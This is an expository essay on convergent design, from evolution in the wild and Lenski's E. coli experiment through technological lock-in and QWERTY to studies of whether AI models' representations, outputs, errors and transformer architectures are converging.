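A list of convergences cannot show how often evolution repeats itself, because nobody knows how many lineages faced the same problem without evolving the same solution. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among meat-eating mammals. Five would be half of the lineages that hunted in a way that made sabre teeth useful if there were ten of them, but only one in twenty if there were a hundred. Blount and colleagues add that one could list just as many designs that evolved once, including elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the platypus. They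 also point to New Zealand, which had no native land mammals apart from bats. Flightless wrens, meat-eating parrots and a bat that forages on the ground evolved there, rather than copies of mammals found elsewhere.

In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006), the palaeobiologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that biologists considered unique with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to Live Science, the unique ones included the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and the repeated ones included eyes, ears and the injection of venom. Most of the unique innovations were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones were much younger.

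Vermeij suspected that the old innovations only look unique because time has destroyed the evidence of other cases. This effect could be strong. Suppose an innovation arose in five lineages, each with a 20% chance of leaving a trace that we can recognise today. Of the innovations like this that we know about, about 61% would appear to have arisen exactly once. If the chance of leaving a trace were 90%, fewer than one in a thousand would. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) reports that Vermeij concluded convergence has probably been common throughout the history of life. But his explanation is hard to check because we can't distinguish a lineage that left no trace from one that never existed.

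The more usual explanation is that unique innovations were extremely improbable, a view that *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) re-examines. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) offers a third possibility, that a design can be the only one of its kind because it came first. Phototrophy, the ability to live on light, arose twice early in the history of life, once using chlorophyll and once using the pigment retinal. The paper argues that phototrophy may not be hard to evolve, but that once these two forms had filled the available niches, any newcomer would have competed poorly at first against organisms that had been improving for a very long time.

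A more recent count by Vermeij and Tracy Thomson fits this idea fairly well. They catalogued 96 distinctive traits that molluscs evolved over 540 million years, such as coiled shells and toothed tongues (UC Davis, *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined*). Of these, 46 appeared in the first 96 million years, about one every 2 million years, and 50 appeared in the remaining 444 million years, about one every 9 million. Many of the traits later evolved again in other molluscs.

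At least part of the slowdown in new mollusc traits probably came from niches that were already full, because new traits became more frequent again after mass extinctions. Extinctions remove established competitors and change the conditions of life, but they don't add to the list of possible designs. Molluscs might also have been running out of useful new traits, as they would if the list of good designs were short. The count of new traits also depends on judgements about what makes a trait distinctive, which may favour the early features that define whole groups.

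### Twelve populations of bacteria

In the laboratory, biologists can control the starting point and know how many lineages faced the same problem. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain, in flasks with a small amount of glucose. Each day his team moves a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold in six to seven generations. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample that it can later revive. The experiment resumed at Michigan State University in September 2025, at 82,000 generations, after some years in Texas (Barrick 2025, *Return of the coli*).

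Blount and colleagues reviewed the results up to about 65,000 generations. How alike the populations are depends on what one compares:

| Respect | Result in the twelve populations |
|---|---|
| Fitness in the flasks | Much higher in all, and similar in most, with small lasting differences |
| Growth and cell size | Faster growth and larger cells in all |
| Genes with useful mutations | Many of the same genes in some or all |
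| Exact changes to the DNA | Rarely the same |
| Mutation rate | Much higher in half |
| Fitness on other foods | Varies considerably |
| Growth on citrate | One population |

In the 51 evolution experiments in their review, on 17 species, fitness tends to be the most repeatable result, followed by visible traits and then genes. This is because selection acts on fitness directly, and on a gene only through its effect on fitness, so two different mutations with the same benefit can succeed equally well. This resembles the ties in Millidge's exp(βS) model, though designs that tie in one environment may perform very differently in another.

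An earlier analysis, which *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (2026) revisits, found that fitness had not converged to a maximum either. Fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, or two decades, even in a constant environment with one main food.

A second kind of experiment tests how well selection can erase the effects of different histories. Researchers took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to a different sugar, maltose. Their fitness on maltose varied greatly at first, but was much the same after 1,000 more generations. Other experiments have found less complete convergence, especially when the populations had been apart for longer or had adapted to less similar conditions.

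### The population that learned to use citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it, and its numbers grew several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by 65,000 generations, although their flasks contained citrate too.

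The ability to use citrate might have needed only a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might have needed earlier mutations that made the last step possible, and only one population happened to have them. To test this, Blount, Lenski and their colleagues revived frozen bacteria from 16 points in that population's past and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. If one rare mutation had been enough, the starting point should not have mattered, so the result supports the explanation that earlier mutations were needed.

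*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) and other later work show why the starting point mattered. In the original ancestor, the ability to use citrate would have been slightly beneficial, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were much more beneficial and would have driven it out. Those glucose mutations then made using citrate harmful. Further mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria live on acetate, a waste product of glucose, made it slightly beneficial again. By then, large improvements on glucose had become rare, so a weak citrate user could survive long enough to improve.

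The population thus spent thousands of generations moving away from its largest food supply because other changes had a larger immediate benefit. The row of nine designs has the same kind of trap, although this population escaped without anyone planning it. Running twelve populations also helped. If each had a 1 in 12 (8%) chance of evolving to use citrate in that time, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 65%. This estimate rests on one success, so the true chance could be quite different, but parallel lines are clearly worth having when the discovery is this uncertain.

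Another replay gives direct evidence for stepping stones. In one of the other populations, two lineages competed early on, and the less fit one eventually won. When researchers replayed the contest, that lineage won because it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. Like program B in Harris's tree, it mattered more for its descendants than for its own fitness. A breeder who kept only the fittest strain at the start would have discarded it.

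### Citrate use under direct selection

Other researchers later found that *E. coli* could evolve citrate use much sooner in conditions that strongly favoured any cell able to use citrate. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor describes the dispute that followed, which included a claim that the change required no new genetic information, and considers the dispute more about semantics than science. Blount and colleagues accept that such citrate-using mutants exist but stress that researchers needed prolonged, intense and focused selection to find them.

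The finding weakens one reading of Lenski's experiment, on which citrate use is so improbable that it might never have evolved. Ordinary *E. coli* can evolve it when no other adaptation gives a larger advantage. But the finding does not overturn the result of the replays, in which whether citrate use evolved depended on which point in the population's history the bacteria came from. Direct selection removed most of the competition from glucose mutations that had held citrate users back in Lenski's experiment. In an environment that also favored other adaptations, a population's history determined whether and when it reached this design.

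Even under direct selection, ancestry affects how many mutations a strain needs to reach a given design. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) explains that a cell needs two transporters to get the full benefit of citrate. One brings citrate in and sends out a smaller molecule, such as succinate, and the other recovers that molecule. K12, a common laboratory strain, switches on the second transporter whenever succinate is present, so it needs a mutation only for the first. Lenski's strain, which belongs to the same species, needs a mutation for each.

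### Several types in one flask

*Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023) describes a lineage that still could not use citrate but persisted after citrate users became dominant. Two or more types have also stably coexisted in many of the other populations. This bears on Millidge's claim that species create niches for others, because the researchers supplied one main food and a uniform environment, and the bacteria added new opportunities through their waste products. So far, however, each flask seems to contain only a handful of niches, far short of the endless branching that would require r to stay at 1 or more.

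Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, looked for the origin of this coexistence. They took existing strains, each with one or two of five beneficial mutations from the experiment's early generations, and competed them in pairs, with one strain starting at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the population. In about 80% of the pairs, a strain's fitness depended on how common it was, and its advantage usually shrank as it spread. Biologists had generally treated the benefit of these mutations as fixed.

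Part of the cause is that a fast-growing strain uses up the glucose sooner when it is common, leaving less time for its advantage to build up. Suppose a mutant grows 10% faster than its ancestor and the population grows a hundredfold each day. In the model, the mutant gains about 0.46 on the ancestor each day on a logarithmic scale when it is rare, and about 0.42 when it is common. Because the advantage shrinks but never disappears, this effect only delays the mutant's takeover. Only two of the pairs showed a full reversal, in which each strain outgrew the other when rare, as stable coexistence requires. Some other interaction must have caused those reversals. Millidge's formula and Harris's theorem both assume fixed fitness. That assumption fails even in a flask designed for simplicity, but fitness usually doesn't change enough to save the losing design.

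### Farming, writing and states

In both nature and the laboratory, Blount and colleagues find that close relatives repeat one another's solutions more often than distant ones do, because they start with similar genes and ways of developing. Human societies are an extreme case. Their members all belong to one species and have nearly the same brain, so we should expect societies to reach similar solutions often.

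Human societies have arrived at the same designs more than once. People began farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes, among other places, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Writing arose separately in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and probably in Egypt. States with rulers, taxes and armies formed in both the Old World and the Americas, whose peoples had been separated since long before anyone farmed. The Americas are the closest thing we have to a second run of history, and a Spanish soldier arriving in Mexico in 1519 could recognise cities, markets, priests and kings.

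The means differed, as they do for the woodpecker and the aye-aye. Farmers in the Middle East relied on wheat and barley, those in China on rice and millet, and those in Mexico on maize. The Incas ran an empire of millions without a conventional script and kept their accounts on knotted cords. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody there used carts, perhaps because there were no large animals to pull them. Each state needed records and transport, and used what its region and history provided.

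These replays are limited as evidence. The warmer, steadier climate after the ice age may have made farming possible in many places at once, so its timing may reflect a shared cause as well as independent invention. There are also few independent cases. Nearly everyone now lives in a state, but most of today's states owe their form to conquest, colonisation or imitation. Similarly, almost every alphabet in use descends from one that Semitic-speaking people developed in the second millennium BC. The alphabet's worldwide success shows that it is useful and easy to copy, but we can't tell from it whether other societies would have invented one, because few needed to once it had spread.

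### Dominant designs

The range of designs in a market often narrows in a similar way within a few decades. In the 1970s William Abernathy and James Utterback, who studied innovation in industry, described a common sequence. Firms first try out many competing forms of a new product. Then one form, the dominant design, becomes what buyers expect and rivals have to match. After that, firms put most of their effort into making that design cheaper and better.

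Cars are the standard example. Steam, electric and petrol cars competed in the 1890s, and as late as 1904 steam cars alone came in dozens of forms. By the 1920s most cars had a petrol engine at the front and a closed steel body. In terms of the search problem, the industry had moved from exploration to exploitation. That can be sensible when the winning design is good, because improvements to a single design accumulate. But a dominant design can be displaced, and electric cars returned about a century after losing the early contest, when batteries were much better and concern about emissions had changed what buyers and governments valued.

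### Lock-in under increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur explained how a market could narrow in this way without choosing the best design. Many technologies have increasing returns. They become more valuable as more people adopt them, because users gain experience, makers improve the product, or users need to be compatible with each other. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once, with no rule about which side to drive on. Drivers choose at random at first. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, and no individual has a reason to switch back.

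In his main model, customers who prefer technology A and customers who prefer technology B arrive in random order. Suppose the preference is worth 3 units to each customer, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. A customer who prefers B will still choose A if A is ahead by more than 3 adopters. The lead goes up or down by one with each arrival until one technology is ahead by 4, which takes 16 customers on average. From then on, everyone picks the leader. Someone who knew all the preferences but not the order of arrival could not predict which technology would win. If popularity instead made a technology less attractive, new customers would tend to choose the one that had fallen behind, and the two would share the market.

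A simpler model is an urn that starts with one ball for design A and one for design B. Each customer draws a ball, buys that design, and returns the ball with another of the same kind. Kattuman and Lewis (2007), in *A Diagnostic for Lock-in*, use urns of this type to study how a small lead in market share can grow. In the simplest urn, the chance of drawing each design is proportional to its number of balls. Each design's share then settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so both designs normally survive. One design takes over only when the feedback is stronger than proportional.

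Suppose, then, that each design's pull on customers grows with the square of its number of balls, and that B is the better design, with a pull 20% stronger than A's for the same number. If A happens to win the early draws, the chances change as follows:

| Balls for A and B | Chance that the next customer picks A |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/(1 + 1.2) = 45% |
| 2 and 1 | 4/(4 + 1.2) = 77% |
| 3 and 1 | 9/(9 + 1.2) = 88% |
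| 4 and 1 | 16/(16 + 1.2) = 93% |
| 5 and 1 | 25/(25 + 1.2) = 95% |

The chance that A wins all five of these draws is about 27%. If the draws continue forever, one design always ends up with every further sale, and the chance that it is A, the worse one, is about 41%. If A wins, an observer who saw only the final market would see only A being sold and could easily mistake that for proof of A's quality.

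Lock-in to a worse design is less likely when someone owns the better one, a case Arthur excludes by assuming that both technologies are open to all. Suppose A is worth 10 units to its first user and gains 1 with each adopter, while B is worth 4 at first and gains 3. The first customer chooses A and so does everyone after, although the fifth and all later customers would have been better off if everyone had chosen B. A firm that owned B could prevent this by paying the first customer a little over 6 units, the second a little over 3 and the third a token sum to break a tie, after which customers would choose B without a subsidy. If the firm waited until A had 100 users, it would have to subsidise 36 customers at a total cost of about 1,900 units. Early sponsorship can therefore prevent lock-in cheaply, provided that somebody already knows which design is better. However, Arthur (1989), in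 *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that lock-in can become more severe when customers choose according to what they expect others to adopt.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it became standard through early accidents and that typists stayed with it because everyone else had learned it too. IIASA, the research institute that published Arthur's working paper, likewise presents QWERTY as an inefficient layout that dominates because of increasing returns. The usual evidence for its inefficiency is a rival layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. The US Navy reported after a wartime trial that typists who switched to Dvorak's layout soon repaid the cost of retraining.

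The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis rejected this account in 1990, arguing that the Navy trial was poorly controlled and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A US government trial in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining typists. Sceptics also set a stricter test for lock-in, which FindLaw reproduces: a superior alternative must exist, people must know about it, and the costs of switching must not be high. QWERTY is a poor example by this standard, since nobody has shown that Dvorak's layout is enough better to justify switching.

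The sceptics who doubt that QWERTY holds its users back much have the stronger case, but that does not make it the best layout. Forty keys can be arranged in nearly 10⁴⁸ ways, and manufacturers have seriously tried only a handful. QWERTY was made for mechanical typewriters but is now used on touchscreens, where none of the original engineering constraints apply. People's familiarity with the layout explains this better than any special merit for typing with two thumbs.

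Comparing the standards adopted by separate networks reveals more than the popularity of any single standard. *Path Dependence* notes that a railway benefits from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects to. Britain, Russia and Spain accordingly each settled on a largely uniform gauge, but the three gauges differ. Similarly, drivers keep left in Japan and right in France. Lock-in among roughly equal options would produce this pattern of conformity within networks and differences between them. By contrast, separate lineages evolved camera eyes, and peoples with no contact each developed farming, so merit is a more plausible explanation for those designs. There is no comparable test of QWERTY, because the French and German keyboards are modified copies of it.

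## Are AI models coming to represent and say the same things?

Language models from rival companies often give much the same answer to the same question. The models might have converged independently, as human and octopus eyes did, or they might share a source. It is hard to tell which, because most large models learn from overlapping parts of the internet, and some learn from other models' output. Researchers have looked for convergence both in the models' internal representations and in what they write.

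### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A network represents each input as a list of numbers. The length of these lists can differ between networks, so researchers usually compare which inputs each network treats as alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and Huh and colleagues expected larger models to recover more of the reality behind them. They also expected this convergence to have an end point, but their claim covers only a model's representations, not its whole design.

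They first compared 78 vision models with various architectures, training data and objectives. Models that did well on many visual tasks represented photographs in similar ways, while weaker models differed more from one another. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models.

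The measure they used counts mutual nearest neighbours. Suppose there are five captioned pictures, and each model's two nearest neighbours for each are as follows:

| Picture or caption | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Dog | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, forest | dog, cat | 1 |
| Forest | wolf, dog | wolf, dog | 2 |
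| Car | forest, wolf | cat, dog | 0 |

The models share seven neighbours out of ten, for a score of 0.7. With k neighbours and n items, two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here, so 0.7 is weak evidence of agreement. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, which lowers the chance level to about 0.01. Their highest score was 0.16, which is 16 times the chance level but still means the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

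Mutual neighbours also don't measure distance. If the language model placed the car ten times further from everything else, all the lists in the table would stay the same.

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few. If each task ruled out nine-tenths of the remaining candidates, six tasks would reduce a million candidates to one. Second, larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expected this tendency to grow with size. The second reason depends on there being a single best representation, which is part of what would have to be shown to conclude that improvement converges on one best design. The first does not depend on this, but several equally good representations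 could remain.

They also gave a proof for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. A certain kind of network learns which observations tend to occur together. At its optimum, the similarity between events a and b is, up to a constant, log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))]. If each event occurs 10% of the time and both occur together 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.05/0.01, or 5, and its log is about 1.6. The probabilities are the same whether the network sees pictures or captions, so the similarities are too.

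Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues doubted that a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They accepted that two models cannot fully converge if they receive different information, and found that more detailed captions brought the models closer. They also limited the hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks, since a protein model and a self-driving car may have little in common.

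### How network size affects the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can appear more alike simply because they are larger. Wider networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and some measures find similarity between long lists even when the numbers are random. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network and compares them with those in another. For unrelated networks, the CKA score grows roughly with the length of the lists divided by the number of inputs.

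Researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck. If each pair had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a lucky match, two 12-layer networks, with 144 pairs, would have a 13% chance of at least one. Two 40-layer networks, with 1,600 pairs, would have an 80% chance. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but greater depth still makes a lucky match more likely.

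Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They recomputed the best score for many shuffles and set a threshold that only about 5% of those scores exceeded. The calibrated score is (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), or zero if that is negative. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the calibrated score falls with size even though the original score rises.

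Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures as in the original study. The correlation between the language model's ability and the CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and the mutual-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their representations matched those of the vision models more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. The researchers concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

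### From a thousand pictures to millions

With only a thousand pictures, two models may choose the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. If the set has just one other car, both models are likely to match a car with it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 pictures as queries but let the models choose neighbours from much larger sets. In a large set, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same type of car. Agreement fell sharply:

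| Pictures to choose from | Agreement on ten nearest | Agreement on the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so a larger set does not by itself eliminate agreement. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set. In a set of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, enough to cover a broad category. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but differ on finer distinctions.

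The link with ability also depended on how fine the comparison was. With a million pictures, better language models no longer matched the vision model more closely when the comparison used ten neighbours, but they did when it used 10,000. Even on the original 1,024 pictures, recent language models fell below the 2024 trend when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued on two tests closer to text prediction. Koepke and colleagues did not also scale up the vision models, so a better vision model might still produce a closer match.

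Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, but this explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the order of all the distances, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% as high as agreement between two vision models.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

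In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by You, Jang and colleagues, challenged the conclusion that only local structure converges. It argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because mutual neighbours record which nearby items belong together, while CKA compares numerical values across the whole set. To compare relationships across the whole set without comparing distances, You, Jang and colleagues used a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins every item with the least total length. For 1,024 pictures the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

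After calibration, this score was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size. You et al. then put the distances in both models on a common scale and gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|ln r|/τ), where r is the ratio between its lengths in the two models and a smaller τ is stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one model gets a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost 0 at τ = 0.01. At these settings, the average agreement between trees fell to 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its original level. The rise with model size also flattened, which is more telling than the lower scores because stricter tests lower any score.

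Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the tree measure adds less than it appears to. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared, so the measure mostly repeats the comparison of single nearest neighbours.

Shi and colleagues also questioned the evidence against global convergence. Calibration can reverse a trend when the threshold rises quickly with size, as in the example of the small and large models. In one family of language models, it changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated trend kept its direction. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. Their objection concerns the calibration of CKA and does not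 affect the agreement on neighbours.

Models can also give identical outputs when their representations have different geometries. A network that represents an input as 3 and multiplies by 2 gives the same answer as one that represents it as 6 and multiplies by 1. When the representation is a longer list of numbers, such changes can stretch some directions more than others, which alters the distances between inputs. Shi and colleagues proved that in a simple type of network, two training runs on the same data can end with different distances because they started from different random weights. More data does not remove this difference, but penalising large weights during training does.

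### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, based on requests people had typed to chatbots. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model, turned the answers into lists of numbers, and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers from the same model were also repetitive, averaging above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

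In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, labelled 2,150 answers from 43 other models in the original study and found one dominant metaphor for time, rather than the two groups originally described. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Most of the 144 metaphors they found were rare. Their analysis confirms that the answers are highly concentrated, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

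The similarity scores are harder to interpret without a suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same request score much higher even when their ideas differ, because they share a subject and usually a style. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as a river and a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Same-request answers are therefore more alike than this baseline, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

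Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if each model had an entirely separate style, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is closer to the first figure, but neither figure shows how many to expect from 25 truly different writers.

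The study also did not compare the models with people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so models may favour it because people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Changing the instructions recovered some variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A model's usual answers are therefore less varied than its output can be, but the evidence that instructions produce new ideas is weak.

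### Shared mistakes

A second model is more useful to a search if it succeeds where the first fails. Suppose three models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they always fail on the same questions, the vote is right only 80% of the time and the extra models add nothing. Four searches from the same starting point in the row of nine designs have the same problem.

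Language models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

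Shared errors are better evidence of common training than shared correct answers. Two independently trained models can both name Canberra as Australia's capital simply because it is correct. If both answer Sydney, they may have been trained on the same mistaken text. This evidence is not conclusive, since Sydney is Australia's largest city and therefore a natural wrong guess. A faulty answer key would also make two correct models appear to share a mistake.

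### A shared world, shared data or shared post-training

Models may resemble one another because they learn about the same world or from the same documents. Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, could also make them similar. So could similarities in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers reward the kinds of answer they prefer. Most studies of similarity can't separate these causes.

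Comparisons between vision and language models offer the best evidence that models become alike because they learn about the same world, since the two learn from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues, for example, estimated which colours are similar from which ones occur near each other in photographs. Their estimates roughly matched both human perception and the similarities learned from text. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and often put both on the same web page, so Koepke and colleagues expected overlapping internet data alone to produce broad agreement.

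There is also a philosophical objection, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes by arguing that correlations cannot settle what a representation is about. If a pattern in a network responds to dogs and to foxes at dusk, it could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or anything that looks like a dog. Finding the same pattern in two networks would not settle which it represents. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the claim that they converge on reality, partly because the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to be converging towards.

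Changing the training method while keeping the data the same gives more direct evidence about causes. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved that networks trained to match two observations of the same scene learn the same representation from different kinds of data, apart from a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged. On the same collection of text, this method needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-word prediction to reach the same alignment with vision models. Their text model, with only 109 million weights, aligned with leading vision models better than language models with up to 72 billion. Alignment therefore depends on which observations are paired in training, as well as on shared data and scale.

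Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear translation aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist at any scale. Balestriero and LeCun's proof of exact agreement requires text and pictures to record the same scenes, so the two results are compatible if ordinary text and pictures do not. In that case, models of the same world share a representation only when they receive equivalent information about it.

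The evidence on post-training is thinner. Koepke and colleagues repeated their test of recent language models using only those without post-training, and agreement with vision models still levelled off. Post-training therefore did not cause the levelling-off, but the test did not examine written answers. Jiang and colleagues do not establish why models give similar answers, but list training data, post-training and contamination by AI-written text among the possible causes. They warn that combining models may add little variety if the models share these influences.

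A controlled experiment could separate the causes by training models of the same size and architecture, some on the same data and some on collections with no documents in common and no AI-written text. Researchers would compare the models' answers before and after post-training. If one cause accounted for all the similarity, the results would be:

| Models compared | Shared world | Shared data or distillation | Shared post-training |
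|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data, no post-training | Alike | Different | Different |
| Same data, no post-training | Alike | Alike | Different |
| Separate data, same post-training | Alike | Different | Alike |

None of these studies of representations and written answers made the full comparison. The models trained on separate data, with no post-training, would matter most for testing the end-point claim, because similarity between them could not come from copying. They would also need different architectures to rule out a common design as the cause.

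## Are AI architectures settling on one design?

Researchers would struggle to find large language models with different architectures for such an experiment, because nearly all large language models are transformers. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. An attention layer gives each token information from earlier tokens, with most weight on the relevant ones. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. After the last block, the model predicts the next token.

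The AI researcher Raschka observes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, that GPT-2 from 2019 is structurally very similar to models such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. The newsletter ByteByteGo claims in *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* that every major open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture-of-experts transformer. In this design, each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward networks. Developers of the leading closed models publish much less about their designs, so there is less evidence about them.

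The transformer's dominance is weak evidence that independent lines of development would arrive at it, because the design has spread by copying rather than by repeated invention. All these models descend from one 2017 design, and open-weight developers study each other's technical reports.

### What the published designs share

Besides attention and mixture of experts, most current designs have residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a stable range. These designs differ most in how attention works. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, or 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million.

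Three technical reports describe different ways to reduce this work: the Chinese *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Korean *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a smaller general-purpose model.

| Model | Weights (active for each token) | Change to attention |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Compresses the record of earlier tokens, and in some layers consults only part of it |
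| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion (15 billion) | Uses linear attention in three of every four attention layers |
| Mellum 2 | 12 billion (2.5 billion) | Looks only at nearby tokens in three of every four layers |

When processing a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27% as much computation as its predecessor for each new token and 10% as much memory to store earlier tokens. DeepSeek kept the transformer and its mixture-of-experts layers but also redesigned the residual connections. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) split a 40-layer network into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder, again with mixture-of-experts layers throughout.

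### Hybrids and diffusion models

Linear attention replaces standard attention's comparisons between tokens with a fixed-size memory, which the model updates as each token arrives. State-space models such as Mamba also keep one. Doubling the length of a text doubles the computation instead of quadrupling it, but a fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that linear attention does about as well as standard attention on most tasks but is worse at retrieving information from the text.

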